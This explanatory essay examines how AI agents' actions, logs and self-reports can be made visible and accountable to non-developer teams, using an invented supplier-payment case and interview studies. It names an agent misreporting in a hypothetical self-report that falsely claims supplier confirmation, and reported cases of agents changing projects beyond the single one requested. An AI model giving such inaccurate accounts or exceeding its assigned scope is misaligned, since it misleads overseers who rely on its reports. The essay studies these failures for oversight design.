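# Making AI agents' actions visible and understandable to teams

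## AI agents, the records they leave and the people who read them

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools. It can open files, send messages, search the web or change entries in a database. Some agents work for one person, while a team agent serves several people at once, usually from inside a chat channel, a shared document or a task tracker. Many of those people are non-developers, such as managers, designers, accountants or caseworkers, who work with an agent or feel the effects of its work but do not build software. They need a way to find out what the agent did. It is harder to determine whether finding out also makes anyone accountable, meaning that they must justify the result to people who can impose consequences.

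### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model, which interprets the situation and picks the next move, from the rest of the agent, which supplies memory, tools and a connection to the outside world.

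Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in its developer documentation how the model and the software take turns. The software sends the model a request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with text, a request for one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a single action through outside software, including its inputs and result. The software runs the calls and returns the results to the model, which replies again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call, and that reply is the final message.

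Anthropic's worked example starts with a request to fix some failing tests in a program. The model first sends a request to run the tests, and the software returns three failures. Next, the model requests to read two files. It then requests an edit to one of them and another run of the tests, which all pass. On the fourth turn, it makes no request and reports that it has fixed the bug and that all three tests pass. A bigger job can involve a chain of dozens of requests. The model never acts on a file directly, because the software carries out or refuses each request. After a refusal, the model typically tries another route or reports that it could not continue.

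Older methods of explaining AI fit this pattern badly, because researchers built most of them for programs that give one output for one input. A typical case is a classifier that sorts job advertisements into IT jobs and others. Two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, score how far each part of the input pushed the output one way or the other, so that the word "software" in an advertisement, for instance, gets a high score for IT. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that with an agent the thing to explain is a whole trajectory, which they write as

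τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s is the agent's internal state at a given step, a is the action it takes and o is what the outside world returns. Success or failure applies to the whole sequence.

A test they ran gives this some support. An agent attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks, and a separate AI model checked the log of each run for six kinds of fault. One was losing track of the situation, for example by carrying forward a condition that no longer held. This fault appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Faulty tool calls were more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), so checking only for those would have revealed little about which tasks had failed. The sample was small, an AI labelled the faults, and the results show only correlation.

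### An invented payment

In an invented example, a finance team shares an agent in its chat channel. On Tuesday, a team member writes that a supplier has new bank details, attaches an invoice, and asks the agent to update the details and pay. The agent opens the invoice and finds the supplier in the accounts system. It replaces the old account number with the one on the invoice, schedules the payment and posts in the channel: "Bank details updated and payment of 12,400 euros scheduled for Friday." Nobody has called the supplier to confirm the new account.

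The agent's last action, the payment, looks correct by itself because the supplier, amount and date all match the request. But whether the money reaches the right place depends on an earlier step, when the agent copied a number from an attachment into the supplier's record. An explanation of the payment alone would leave out that step.

### Four records of one run

A run like this can leave four records. They look alike on a screen because they are all lines of text, but they have different writers.

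| Record | Who or what writes it | What it might hold for the invented payment |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The model, before it acts | "Read the invoice, update the bank details, schedule the payment" |
| Stated reasoning | The model, before or while it acts | "The invoice shows a new account number, so the supplier record is out of date" |
| Action log | The surrounding software | Supplier record changed, 10:42, success; payment scheduled, 10:43, success |
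| Self-report | The model, usually in its final message | "Bank details updated and payment of 12,400 euros scheduled for Friday" |

A stated plan is useful because people can object to it before the agent acts. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, cites products that show the user a plan and wait for explicit approval. But a plan records what the agent intended before it had all the facts, so even a sound one can go wrong. In the paper's example, a shopping agent plans to compare prices at several stores and the user agrees, but the cheapest store turns out to be unable to ship until the following month.

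Stated reasoning is the text in which a model works through a problem, and readers seldom see the original. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, no setting returns the raw text. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on Claude 5 and later models they have to request it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which the raw reasoning is withheld and a summary is available on request. A panel showing an agent's "thinking" from either company therefore contains a summary at most.

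The action log is the only one of the four records that the agent does not write. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes such a log for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. For every tool call, the log records the tool's name, whether the call succeeded and how long it took. It also shows whether a person approved or rejected the action, or whether it went ahead automatically under existing permissions. One identifier links everything that followed from a single request. Other fields include the user's email address, the time of the event and the size of the result in bytes.

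The details such a log leaves out matter just as much to a finance team. In current versions, the text of the request, Claude's responses and the inputs to the tools are all off by default. With those settings, a log of the invented payment could show that a tool changed a supplier record at 10:42 but not show the old or new account number. The company's own monitoring system also receives none of this until an administrator sets up the export. There is a privacy reason for these defaults. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft industry standard for agent logs, also makes recording messages optional and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. The standard has fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, and OpenTelemetry also defines fields for the inputs and result of each tool call, but a particular company may not fill them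 in.

Even a full log contains some of the agent's own words. For example, if the accounts system has a box for the reason for a change and the agent enters "confirmed by supplier", the log will record that phrase as an input to the tool. This is good evidence that the agent sent the phrase, but no evidence that the supplier confirmed anything.

Most people will read the agent's self-report rather than its other records, because it is short and arrives where they are already looking. Researchers can measure how well self-reports match the logs, but the design of the agent loop already gives two reasons to be cautious about self-reports. On long runs, the software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may be lost. An agent can also hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which passes back only its final response. Unless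 the main agent checks the work, its report on that part of the job is based on the sub-agent's self-report.

Team members usually see these records together in a trace, a step-by-step display that typically mixes logged actions, the agent's comments and screenshots. This mix can mislead readers. OpenAI recommends that developers label each message as commentary or final answer, because without the label software can mistake a remark made before a tool call for the finished result. A person skimming a chat channel could likewise read "Updating the bank details now" and think the update was complete.

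### Visibility, explanation and interpretability

Visibility is a person's practical ability to find out what an agent did, for whom, when and with what effect. The finance manager has it if she can find out, without asking an engineer, that the agent changed the supplier's account number on Tuesday at a colleague's request. An explanation also covers why the agent acted as it did, and is meant for a particular reader and purpose. In this case, the explanation is that the agent treated the invoice as more up to date than the supplier record.

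*Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) proposes that agents should offer users three kinds of explanation: action-process, uncertainty and coordination. For the payment, these might cover how the agent got from a chat message to a bank transfer, how much reason it had to trust the new account number, and which person or system was responsible for each part.

Interpretability is a looser term, and Zhu and colleagues note that writers often use it interchangeably with explainability. In its narrower sense, it is the study of a model's internal workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one branch, mechanistic interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer the computations inside the model. This differs from visibility. In the payment case, a researcher might work out exactly which computations lead a model to copy account numbers from invoices without knowing that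 a finance team's agent did so on Tuesday. The manager might know everything the agent did that day without understanding those computations.

Seeing every step an agent took, then, may not tell a reader why it took them. The log of the invented payment shows that the agent opened the invoice and changed the record, but not why it trusted the invoice or whether it considered a phone call. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, observe that logs of agent runs are also often too long and complex for non-technical users to inspect. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that notifies its user of every draft and schedule change on a social media account. The user, worn out by the notices, misses the one that mattered, about a post moved to coincide with a sensitive event.

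The opposite failure is to give a fluent reason without showing what the agent did. Suppose the agent's stated reasoning had included the sentence "I should confirm these details with the supplier before paying." A hurried reader could easily believe that somebody had confirmed them, but the log contains no call or email to the supplier. For this sort of reason, Chaduvula and colleagues call reasoning traces "necessary but insufficient." They want displays to link each stated intention to the action that followed and to flag any gap between the two.

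Even where stated reasoning matches an agent's actions, it may not be what caused the output. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation or self-report matches what happened and what caused it. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports some evidence that written reasoning in sufficiently large models can be faithful and play a causal part in the output. But a reader in a finance team cannot tell from the text alone whether a given passage is faithful.

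Vineis and colleagues offer a way to make part of the check systematic. Their method breaks a request into separate requirements. At every step, it records whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as settled, whether anything the agent wrote supports it, and whether anything a tool returned supports it. These yes-or-no answers give eight possible combinations for each requirement. For example, one requirement is that the new account really belongs to the supplier. The agent treated this as settled when it scheduled the payment, but no tool had returned anything to establish it. The method is meant to reveal this kind of mismatch.

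A weakness of the method is that it accepts the agent's own words as one of its two kinds of evidence. If the agent had written "the supplier has confirmed the account", the method would label the requirement "self grounded" and count it as consistent. A reader would have to know what the label means to see that nothing outside the agent supported the claim. The method also does not try to judge whether the agent's final answer is correct.

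### Five readers

Bansal and colleagues say an agent needs to tell its user, as it works, what it is about to do, what it is doing, whether there were side effects and whether it achieved the goal. They have in mind a single user, who set the task. The invented payment has at least five interested readers, four of whom did not ask for the payment.

The requester wants to know whether the agent did what she asked and nothing else. She remembers her own message, so she immediately understands both halves of the self-report. To check that the agent did nothing else, she would need the log.

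A colleague who looks after this supplier was away on Tuesday and wants to know what changed in the supplier's record while he was out. He does not know that there was a request, and by the time he is back, the agent's message may be buried under two days of other conversation. A note attached to the supplier's record would serve him better than anything in the channel.

The manager who approves payments asks whether anyone has confirmed the new account with the supplier. This is hard to tell from a log, because a phone call that nobody made leaves no entry. The manager has to know that there should be an entry and notice that it is missing.

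An auditor reviewing the case months later asks who authorised the change of bank details and what proves it. Answering requires attribution, which means linking an action to the agent that took it and to the person who requested it or is responsible for it. A log may show that the change went through automatically under existing permissions. But the company's rules determine whether the requester's chat message counted as authorisation, and the agent's records do not contain those rules.

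The supplier wants to know whom to contact if the money has gone to the wrong account. It is outside the company and cannot open the chat channel, the trace or the log, so someone on the finance team who has access to them must answer.

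## How visibility is supposed to produce accountability

The idea that visibility makes people answerable predates AI agents and draws on two bodies of theory. Researchers on cooperative work have studied how people who share a document or a chat system keep track of one another. Political theorists have asked what it takes to hold an official or an institution to account. The two groups mean different things by accountability, so a display that achieves one kind may do little for the other.

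### Awareness in shared work

*Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces* (Dourish and Bellotti, 1992) defines awareness as "an understanding of the activities of others" that gives context to one's own activity. It includes the content of a colleague's work, such as which sentence she is rewriting, and its character, such as whether she is fixing the spelling or reorganising the argument.

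Software can make people aware of each other's work in several ways. It can prompt them to write reports for each other, such as a note describing each edit. It can assign fixed roles, so that everyone knows a reviewer will comment on the text and leave the rewriting to its author. Or it can show each person's activity in the shared document, where others can look at it when they need to. Dourish and Bellotti prefer this last approach, which they call shared feedback.

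Written reports, they argue, take the writer effort that mostly benefits other people. The writer also has to guess what readers will need, and controls when they get it. An agent's final message in a chat channel is such a report. Effort hardly matters here, since an agent can write a report in seconds, but the other problems remain. In the invented payment example, the agent's message gave the requester the facts she was waiting for on Tuesday, but left out the old account number, which her colleague might need when he came back two days later.

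Dourish and Bellotti based their case for shared feedback on recordings of four groups of three designers. Each group had 90 minutes to plan an unstaffed post office, its members working in separate rooms with audio or video links. They used a text editor that let everyone type at once and assigned no roles. Designers would stop typing to watch each other, then interrupt with a comment or rearrange the work. They still talked constantly, and warned each other before making changes that affected someone else's text. They rarely used the editor's functions for finding and following a colleague, partly because these were clumsy, and often asked each other instead.

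The study looked at coordination, not blame, in small groups of people who had worked together before. A finance team reading about an agent's work two days later is in a different position. For people who are not online at the same time, Dourish and Bellotti suggest marking the document to show what changed, how, and who changed it. A note on the supplier's record would give the finance team the same information.

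### The window in the door

Erickson and Kellogg, in *Social Translucence* (2000), start with a door at their office at IBM. It opened from a stairwell into a hallway, and anyone who pushed it quickly was likely to hit a person on the other side. A sign asking people to open it slowly did not help much. A glass window, they argue, would work better, for three reasons:

- **Visibility:** people notice a face or a movement more readily than a printed sign.
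- **Awareness:** someone who knows that another person is there will apply the ordinary rule against slamming doors into people.
- **Accountability:** even a person indifferent to hurting anyone has a reason to push gently, because each knows that the other has seen them, and a careless push would bring blame.

Erickson and Kellogg call these three properties of a socially translucent system, but in the door example each one depends on the one before. The last, accountability, requires mutual knowledge. If a manager reads the finance channel without the team realising it, she is aware of what they do, but they have no reason to act as though she were watching. Erickson and Kellogg warn that software can separate awareness from accountability in this way, while in a physical room the two usually occur together.

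Erickson and Kellogg chose the word "translucent" because they did not want everything to be visible. In an election, the people who count the votes should answer to everyone, but voters should not have to answer to others for their votes. Limits on what people can see may also help a group work. Erickson and Kellogg describe 30 authors arranging the chapters of a book by moving paper copies around a room. Anyone could move any chapter without giving a reason, but people usually explained their moves to whoever was standing nearby. Because nobody could follow every conversation, no one person could control the whole book.

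An agent can upset this balance. At IBM, groups used a chat system called Babble for frank conversation among people they knew. When strangers appeared, including once an unannounced software agent, users worried about how outsiders might interpret what they had written. Some groups made rules about admitting new members. Erickson and Kellogg caution against generalising from a few such experiences, but the experiences suggest that a team agent may also make its human colleagues more visible.

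The theory explains how people behave when others can see them, so it gives no reason to think that a log would restrain a language model the way a window restrains someone opening a door. It applies more easily to the people around the agent. For example, a team member might check an invoice more carefully before requesting payment in a channel that her manager reads. Experiments can test whether people feel more responsible in such a setting. Later research on AI has extended the theory into "social transparency", which shows who did what with a system, when and why.

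### An actor and a forum

For Erickson and Kellogg, accountability is mostly a feeling that keeps people to social rules. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can question and judge that conduct. The actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or an audit office. Bovens was writing about the European Union, whose critics complained of accountability deficits without agreeing on what accountability was.

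The process usually has three stages. In the invented payment example, the team member who asked for the payment is the actor, and her manager is the forum. First, she tells the manager what she asked the agent to do and why. The manager then questions her, for example about whether anyone called the supplier to check the new account. Finally, the manager passes judgement. If it is negative, the team member might lose the right to request changes to bank details, or only have an uncomfortable meeting.

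Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences, whether or not anyone imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Some theorists would count reporting and debate as accountability even without that possibility. Bovens avoids the word "sanction", partly because some effective forums have no formal power to punish. In many countries, for example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement but must leave enforcement to others.

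On this definition, transparency is not accountability, because publishing a record may give a forum the information it needs but does not ensure that any forum will examine it. Some forms of control are not accountability either. Requiring a manager to press a button before an agent can pay directs what happens, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. The two can overlap, since people who expect questions later may change what they do now, much as they would at the door with the window.

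Bovens's actors are people or organisations. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, gives a reason to doubt that an agent can take that role, even though it can write an explanation and answer questions about it. She compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but has no intentions. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, apply the same reasoning to machine learning. A finance team can take away its agent's permission to change bank details, which may prevent another mistake, but whoever gave the agent that permission can still be asked to explain the decision.

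### Five premises

Anyone who expects visibility to make people accountable for the invented payment is relying on five premises:

1. A record of the agent's action exists and reaches the right person.
2. The record is accurate.
3. That person can understand it and spot a fault.
4. The action is tied to a person who answers for it.
5. Somebody can make that person explain, repair the damage or bear a consequence.

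The first three are about informing a forum. The fourth identifies the actor, and the fifth covers the questions, the judgement and what follows.

Suppose a fraudster sent the invoice. If all five premises hold, the manager opens the log on Wednesday and finds the old and new account numbers. She notices that it records no call to the supplier, sees who made the request and asks that team member to explain. The team member calls the supplier, discovers the fraud and cancels the payment before Friday. If even one premise fails, this can go wrong.

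The record might not reach the manager. The company may have kept default settings that leave both account numbers out of the log, or the log may be complete but only the IT department can open it. In either case, the manager could have spotted the fault and had the authority to deal with it, but she didn't have the information she needed.

An inaccurate record is more dangerous than a missing one in one respect, because the reader may not realise anything is wrong. Suppose the manager relies on the agent's final message, which reads "New bank details confirmed with supplier, payment scheduled". She reads it, understands it and knows whom to ask, but sees no reason to ask anything, whereas she might have gone looking for a missing record.

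Next, suppose she receives a complete and accurate log of 60 entries, most of them labelled with the names of software functions. Entry 41 is the change of account number, but she may not recognise it. Even if someone translates every line into plain English, she may not know that the company requires a call before any change of bank details, so she may not notice that nobody made one.

The fourth premise fails if the log attributes the change only to "finance-agent". One employee attached the invoice, another wrote "yes, go ahead", and an administrator had previously allowed the agent to change supplier records without approval. The manager knows exactly what went wrong, but each of these three people can say, with some justification, that someone else made the decision.

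The fifth fails if everyone knows who is responsible but nothing happens as a result. Suppose the log shows that the finance director personally told the agent to skip the call. The manager, who works for him, can see the instruction but cannot make him explain it, and nobody above him wants to. The same can happen with someone less powerful if the team accepts "the agent did it" as an answer.

Better displays mainly help with the first three premises, and a well-designed log can also help with the fourth by recording who asked for an action and who allowed it. The fifth depends on authority and rules, which displays can't provide.

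### Seeing without being able to act

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) challenge the assumption behind this argument, that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it. They present ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. They write about algorithmic systems in general, but the same gaps are easy to find in a finance team. The manager with 60 log entries can see what happened without understanding it, while the manager who cannot question her director understands what happened but can't do anything about it.

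With access to the log, the supplier could read every step, discover that nobody had called and document its complaint better, but it could not change the permissions, discipline an employee or recall the payment. *Transparent to whom* reaches a related conclusion, that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience, which a log lacks if nobody examines it.

Bovens can accept all of this, since he already calls transparency a prerequisite for accountability and denies that it is enough. The natural reply to Ananny and Crawford is therefore to add what is missing, a forum with the knowledge to read the record and the power to respond. But accepting their argument means that a company cannot make its agents' work accountable just by buying a product with a better trace.

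But visibility can matter even when a forum does not act. Bovens gives the example of school inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK, who publish their reports on individual schools online. He found little evidence that the reports led many parents to complain or move their children, but local school heads increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. This looks like the effect of the window in the door on a larger scale, although heads who feel this obligation don't necessarily run better schools.

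Being watched may also make the record worse. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that transparency pushes people to hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen is concerned with experts who must justify themselves to the public, so the argument is weaker when the observer is a manager who understands the work. It could still apply to a finance team. An employee who knows that an auditor will read the channel might write "urgent supplier request" when she had actually forgotten the invoice for a month, and the log would then contain a false reason. A partial answer, drawn from Erickson and Kellogg's preference for translucence, is to show the action widely and leave some of the conversation private.

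### Many hands

Nissenbaum objects to the fourth premise. When many people contribute to a computer system, it may be hard to tell who is to blame for a failure, because its most obvious and immediate causes are often far from the decisions that led to it. As Cooper and colleagues summarise her argument, this happens at several levels: a company may have no one person responsible for every decision about its software, separate groups of engineers build different parts, and the result depends on other software and sometimes on hardware that can fail in its own way.

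Machine learning increases the number of people and companies that might be responsible for a harm. Cooper and colleagues point out that a business may use another company's general-purpose model for a specific task. If harm follows, the fault could lie with the training, with vague advice about suitable uses, or with the business's decision to use the model that way. For the invented payment, those responsible could include the company that trained the model, the one that built the agent around it, the administrator who set its permissions and the employee who attached the invoice. The team's own log covers only the last part of this chain. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless consider tracing such harms a technical challenge that people can address.

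Bovens argues that a forum facing the same problem in large public organisations need not always resolve it, and he describes four strategies. Under corporate accountability, the organisation itself answers for the outcome. Under hierarchical accountability, the person at the top answers to outsiders and then questions subordinates internally. Collective accountability lets the forum hold any member responsible for the whole, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair except in small bodies such as cabinets. Individual accountability judges each person by their actual contribution.

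These strategies need very different amounts of visibility. To judge individuals fairly, the manager has to know who attached the invoice, who approved it and who set the permissions. The supplier can ask the company for payment knowing only that its invoice is unpaid, whether an employee or an agent made the mistake.

### Blame on the nearest person

When many people contribute to a failure, there may be nobody to answer for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which the wrong person is blamed. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

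One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water in the steam generator. The operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

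The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how a display can mislead even when it works as designed. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the wings lost lift. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots' loss of control. Elish does not deny that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but she objects that focusing on them hides the role of the people who designed the controls and decided how humans and automation would share the work.

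Elish's paper includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and a newspaper headline blamed a computer mistake. Elish offers several reasons why the technicians escaped blame, including that the accidents became public after months of investigation and that, apart from patients' reports of pain, the technician had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned.

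If that second reason is right, showing people more can expose them to more blame, a risk that the five premises do not mention. Suppose the company gives the finance manager access to every agent's trace, but no extra time to read them and no power to change the agent's permissions. Before, she could honestly say that she did not know about the account number, but now her director can reply that it was on her screen. She would have gained very little control while taking on a large share of the responsibility. This is an extrapolation from reactor and aircraft accidents, and Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

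Her argument also suggests changing the fourth premise: an action should be tied to a person who had real control over it, not just to any person. A log that recorded who let the agent change bank details without approval, and when, would lead people to question the administrator as well as whoever happened to be nearest. Visibility can therefore spread blame more fairly, provided it extends to the decisions that shaped the agent's work.

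### Necessary but not sufficient

The usual reply to these objections is that visibility is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Cooper and colleagues report that proponents of Bovens's framework take this view of transparency and explainability. The claim that visibility is not sufficient is hard to dispute, since the premises can fail separately and several of them concern things that no display can affect.

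How much visibility is needed depends on the kind of accountability. A supplier can hold a company responsible for an unpaid bill without seeing any of the agent's tool calls. But to judge an employee's part in the same mistake fairly, her manager needs to know what she asked for, what the agent did and who had allowed it. Detailed records of an agent's steps are therefore most necessary for judging individuals or finding out what to change, and least necessary when an organisation simply accepts responsibility for the result.

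## What people on teams say they need to see

Bovens, Elish and the other theorists worked out what a record would have to contain for someone to answer for an agent's work. Other researchers have asked people who use AI at work what they want to see. Most of those people work for technology companies, and many build the systems they discussed.

### Who did what, when and why

The idea of showing how colleagues have dealt with an AI system alongside its output is older than current agents. In *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues called this social transparency, a term from earlier research on online networks. They objected that most explanations of AI covered only the algorithm. A salesperson deciding whether to accept a recommended price may also need to know about the client's budget, or what happened when other sellers followed the same advice.

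The researchers held workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies to find out what to show. The participants settled on four items, called the "4W": who did what with the AI system, when, and why. The researchers then built these into a mock-up of a pricing tool. It recommended a price of $100 for a piece of software and listed the factors behind that figure, such as cost and sales quotas. Below that, it showed how many teammates had received a recommendation and how many had sold at the recommended price. It also had entries for three colleagues, each with the person's name, picture and role, whether they accepted the recommendation and made the sale, a comment giving their reasons, and the date.

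The researchers showed this to 29 people, only eight of whom were sellers. The others were mostly designers, data scientists and security analysts. Each played a salesperson and named a price twice, once after seeing the recommendation with its technical explanation and again after seeing the colleagues' entries. The second time, 26 of the 29 named a lower price, and the average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80.

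Their comments suggest why the entries mattered to them. A senior salesperson complained that his real pricing tool gave him a confidence level and "gibberish that the engineers will understand". He could use it only because other sellers told him the background. The director of a security centre said people there often ignored even good recommendations because they did not know what colleagues elsewhere were doing and one change could affect many others.

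The lower prices show that people used the added context, but not that they priced better. The scenario had no correct price, there was no comparison group, and the researchers wrote the colleagues' comments. The researchers say they did not design the study to measure the effect. The prices also moved closer together, with the standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80. People may have learned something useful about the client, or they may have copied their colleagues, which Ehsan et al. warn can lead to errors.

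In the invented payment example, a note on the supplier's record could take this form, with the requester's name, the date and the new invoice as the reason. But in the pricing tool, a person made every decision and wrote down the reason. With an agent, "who" could mean the agent, the person who made the request or the administrator who gave the agent permission, and the agent might write the "why" itself. A reader who sees "supplier has changed banks" next to a colleague's name could mistake a claim from an attachment for that colleague's judgement.

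### What builders want, and what they think others want

For current agents, the most direct evidence comes from *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 13 people at a large technology company. Each had built a tool in which several agents divide up a job, and had used it in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, and five had non-technical ones such as product manager or designer. Their answers about transparency had little in common.

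Some participants wanted a clear statement of the tool's limits. One said that companies launching a product list everything it can do but very rarely what it can't. The finance team, for example, might be told that the agent can read an invoice but cannot tell whether the supplier sent it. People would need to know this before giving the agent any work, and would not find it in a plan, a log or a final message.

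Others wanted to follow the agents step by step. One, speaking as a developer, wanted to know what information an agent had at every moment, because that was where something could go wrong. Another suggested showing the agents' messages as a scrollable group chat, or as a diagram if the work followed a fixed process. A third complained that agents "talk a lot" and wanted a way to jump to the relevant part of the conversation.

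Participants concerned with compliance wanted an audit record showing how the system had reached an answer and what data it had used. A readable trace may not meet this need, because it can leave out routine steps that an auditor may need later. Naik and colleagues conclude that developers, users and those responsible for governance need different things, and that serving one group can make it harder to serve another.

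*Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split between participants. Those with technical jobs wanted detailed control and a way to track exchanges between agents. Those with non-technical jobs preferred guided workflows, simpler oversight and predictable results. This should not count as independent confirmation, though, because the two papers almost certainly draw on the same interviews. Both describe 13 interviews with the same mix of jobs and about nine hours of recordings, and some of their quotations are identical.

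The 2025 paper also describes participants' mental models, meaning their ideas of how the system works. Participants compared a group of agents to a team of experts, the trades on a building site, a personal shopping assistant, and a business whose front office deals with customers while a back office works out of sight. These comparisons could affect what people think to check. Someone who imagines a team of experts might assume that an agent called "reviewer" had examined an invoice as carefully as a human reviewer would. Three of the four comparisons came from the same participant, and nobody knows how common any of them are.

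The five participants with non-technical jobs are this study's closest match to the accountants and caseworkers who share an agent with their team. But all five had built a multi-agent tool, and the researchers required at least intermediate knowledge of generative AI. Participants who said users need only a high-level summary were mostly predicting what other people would want.

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of that prediction. A computer use agent works through the same screens as a person, clicking buttons and filling in forms. Fourteen employees of a technology company designed how such an agent should behave on a coffee chain's website. They expected that customers might want very little information, such as just the name of each action, but six of them wanted more information for themselves.

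One of the six had built a version that showed only action names. When the designer asked the agent to recommend items with oat milk, it opened the menu categories one at a time. The designer could not work out its strategy from the action names or tell whether it was working properly. Another participant, who had turned off the preview of the agent's clicks, did not notice it putting four croissants in the cart.

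No customers took part, so the study cannot show what customers want. A designer looking for faults probably needs more technical detail than someone buying a coffee. But the customer also needs to know about the four croissants, and the designers had trouble noticing such things with the limited display they thought would suit customers. Adding more text did not reliably solve this. One participant began by showing as much as possible about each action and found that it produced "way too much text".

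### When people want to look

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, asked people about their own needs as users. Their 20 participants, also employees of a large technology company, gave instructions to what they thought was an agent but was actually a researcher moving the mouse from another room. They booked holiday accommodation or shopped online, and the researcher deliberately made some mistakes, such as choosing the wrong option or getting stuck in a loop. Other tasks involved spending money or contacting someone.

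Participants wanted the agent's actions to be visible on the screen, but generally agreed that they would be unlikely to watch closely in real life. One pointed out that watching everything would not save much time or energy. Their requests depended on the stage of the task:

- **Before the agent starts:** a plan that highlights risky steps, such as making a payment, so that the user can approve them. Some people wanted to see a plan every time, others only for long or unfamiliar tasks.
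- **While it works:** any decision that the instructions did not settle, and any change to the agreed plan. One participant did not want to hear that the agent was clicking on the only button available.
- **Before a step that cannot be undone:** a request for permission.
- **At the end:** a short summary.

People also disagreed about how much risk justified an interruption. One person thought users would soon let an agent pay for a pizza without asking, but would hesitate over larger purchases. Another wanted to follow every step of registering a bus card, although little was at stake, because they had never done it before.

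One participant wanted the agent to prepare everything and stop only before the final click. In the invented payment example, this would be too late, because the agent would already have replaced the account number. The request to highlight decisions fits this case better, because the important decision was to trust the invoice.

A display that highlights the right decisions is hard to build because something has to recognise those decisions first. Participants who planned to do other work while the agent ran also wanted a warning when it made a mistake. Cheng and colleagues note that this would require the agent to detect its own errors. An agent that trusted the invoice would have no obvious reason to send a warning about it.

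The "Catch-22" in the title of the 2026 paper by Naik and colleagues is also about timing. A Catch-22 is a bind in which each of two things depends on the other. One participant said that businesses need transparency to trust agents and make them part of their operations. But people who are still deciding whether to use agents first want proof that they work, and transparency is not yet their main concern. Another participant noticed that people usually don't care about transparency until something goes wrong.

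By the time a team learns what it needs to see, it may be too late to create the record. If a finance team turns on detailed logging only after discovering a fraud, it cannot recover the inputs the agent received before then. Interviews about what people need have the same problem. A team that has just started using an agent may ask for little more than proof that it works, then want much more after the agent makes its first bad payment.

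### Doubts about what agents say they did

In the largest and most recent of these studies, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed another 115 about how they respond when an agent asks for permission to do something, such as delete a file. The survey went out through industry contacts and social media, and all the respondents whose answers the researchers kept worked in software and used agents.

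Of the 115 respondents, 62.6% doubted some of the actions agents claimed to be taking. 73.0% said they fully understood how agents behave, so at least 41 people claimed full understanding while also having doubts. The interviews suggest that people could hold both views because they felt confident about the results and changes they could inspect but less sure about what happened out of view. One interviewee trusted their tool, "but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to, right?"

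The survey measured respondents' doubt, not how often agents made false claims. Respondents might have doubted accurate reports or missed inaccurate ones, and only a comparison with logs could show whether they did. Their doubt helps to explain why 73.9% of them reviewed the agent's changes themselves and 67.0% looked at its reasoning, logs or sequence of steps.

Of the 107 respondents who had noticed permission requests or were not sure whether they had, 57.9% wanted audit logs or other information they could look at afterwards, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the computer's files that showed "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw".

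Many also admitted that they didn't always read what they already had. Because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information, 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or cut their review short, and a third had become less careful about permission requests over time. Their wish for a log can still be sincere, because people can want a record in case of trouble without planning to read it every day. But a manager with access to a log may not know what is in it.

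Several interviewees had seen an agent do more than they asked while staying within its permissions. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and told it to change a single project, but it changed others too. A log that recorded only whether each action was allowed would have shown nothing wrong. To spot the extra changes, a reader would need to see the original request next to a list of what the agent changed.

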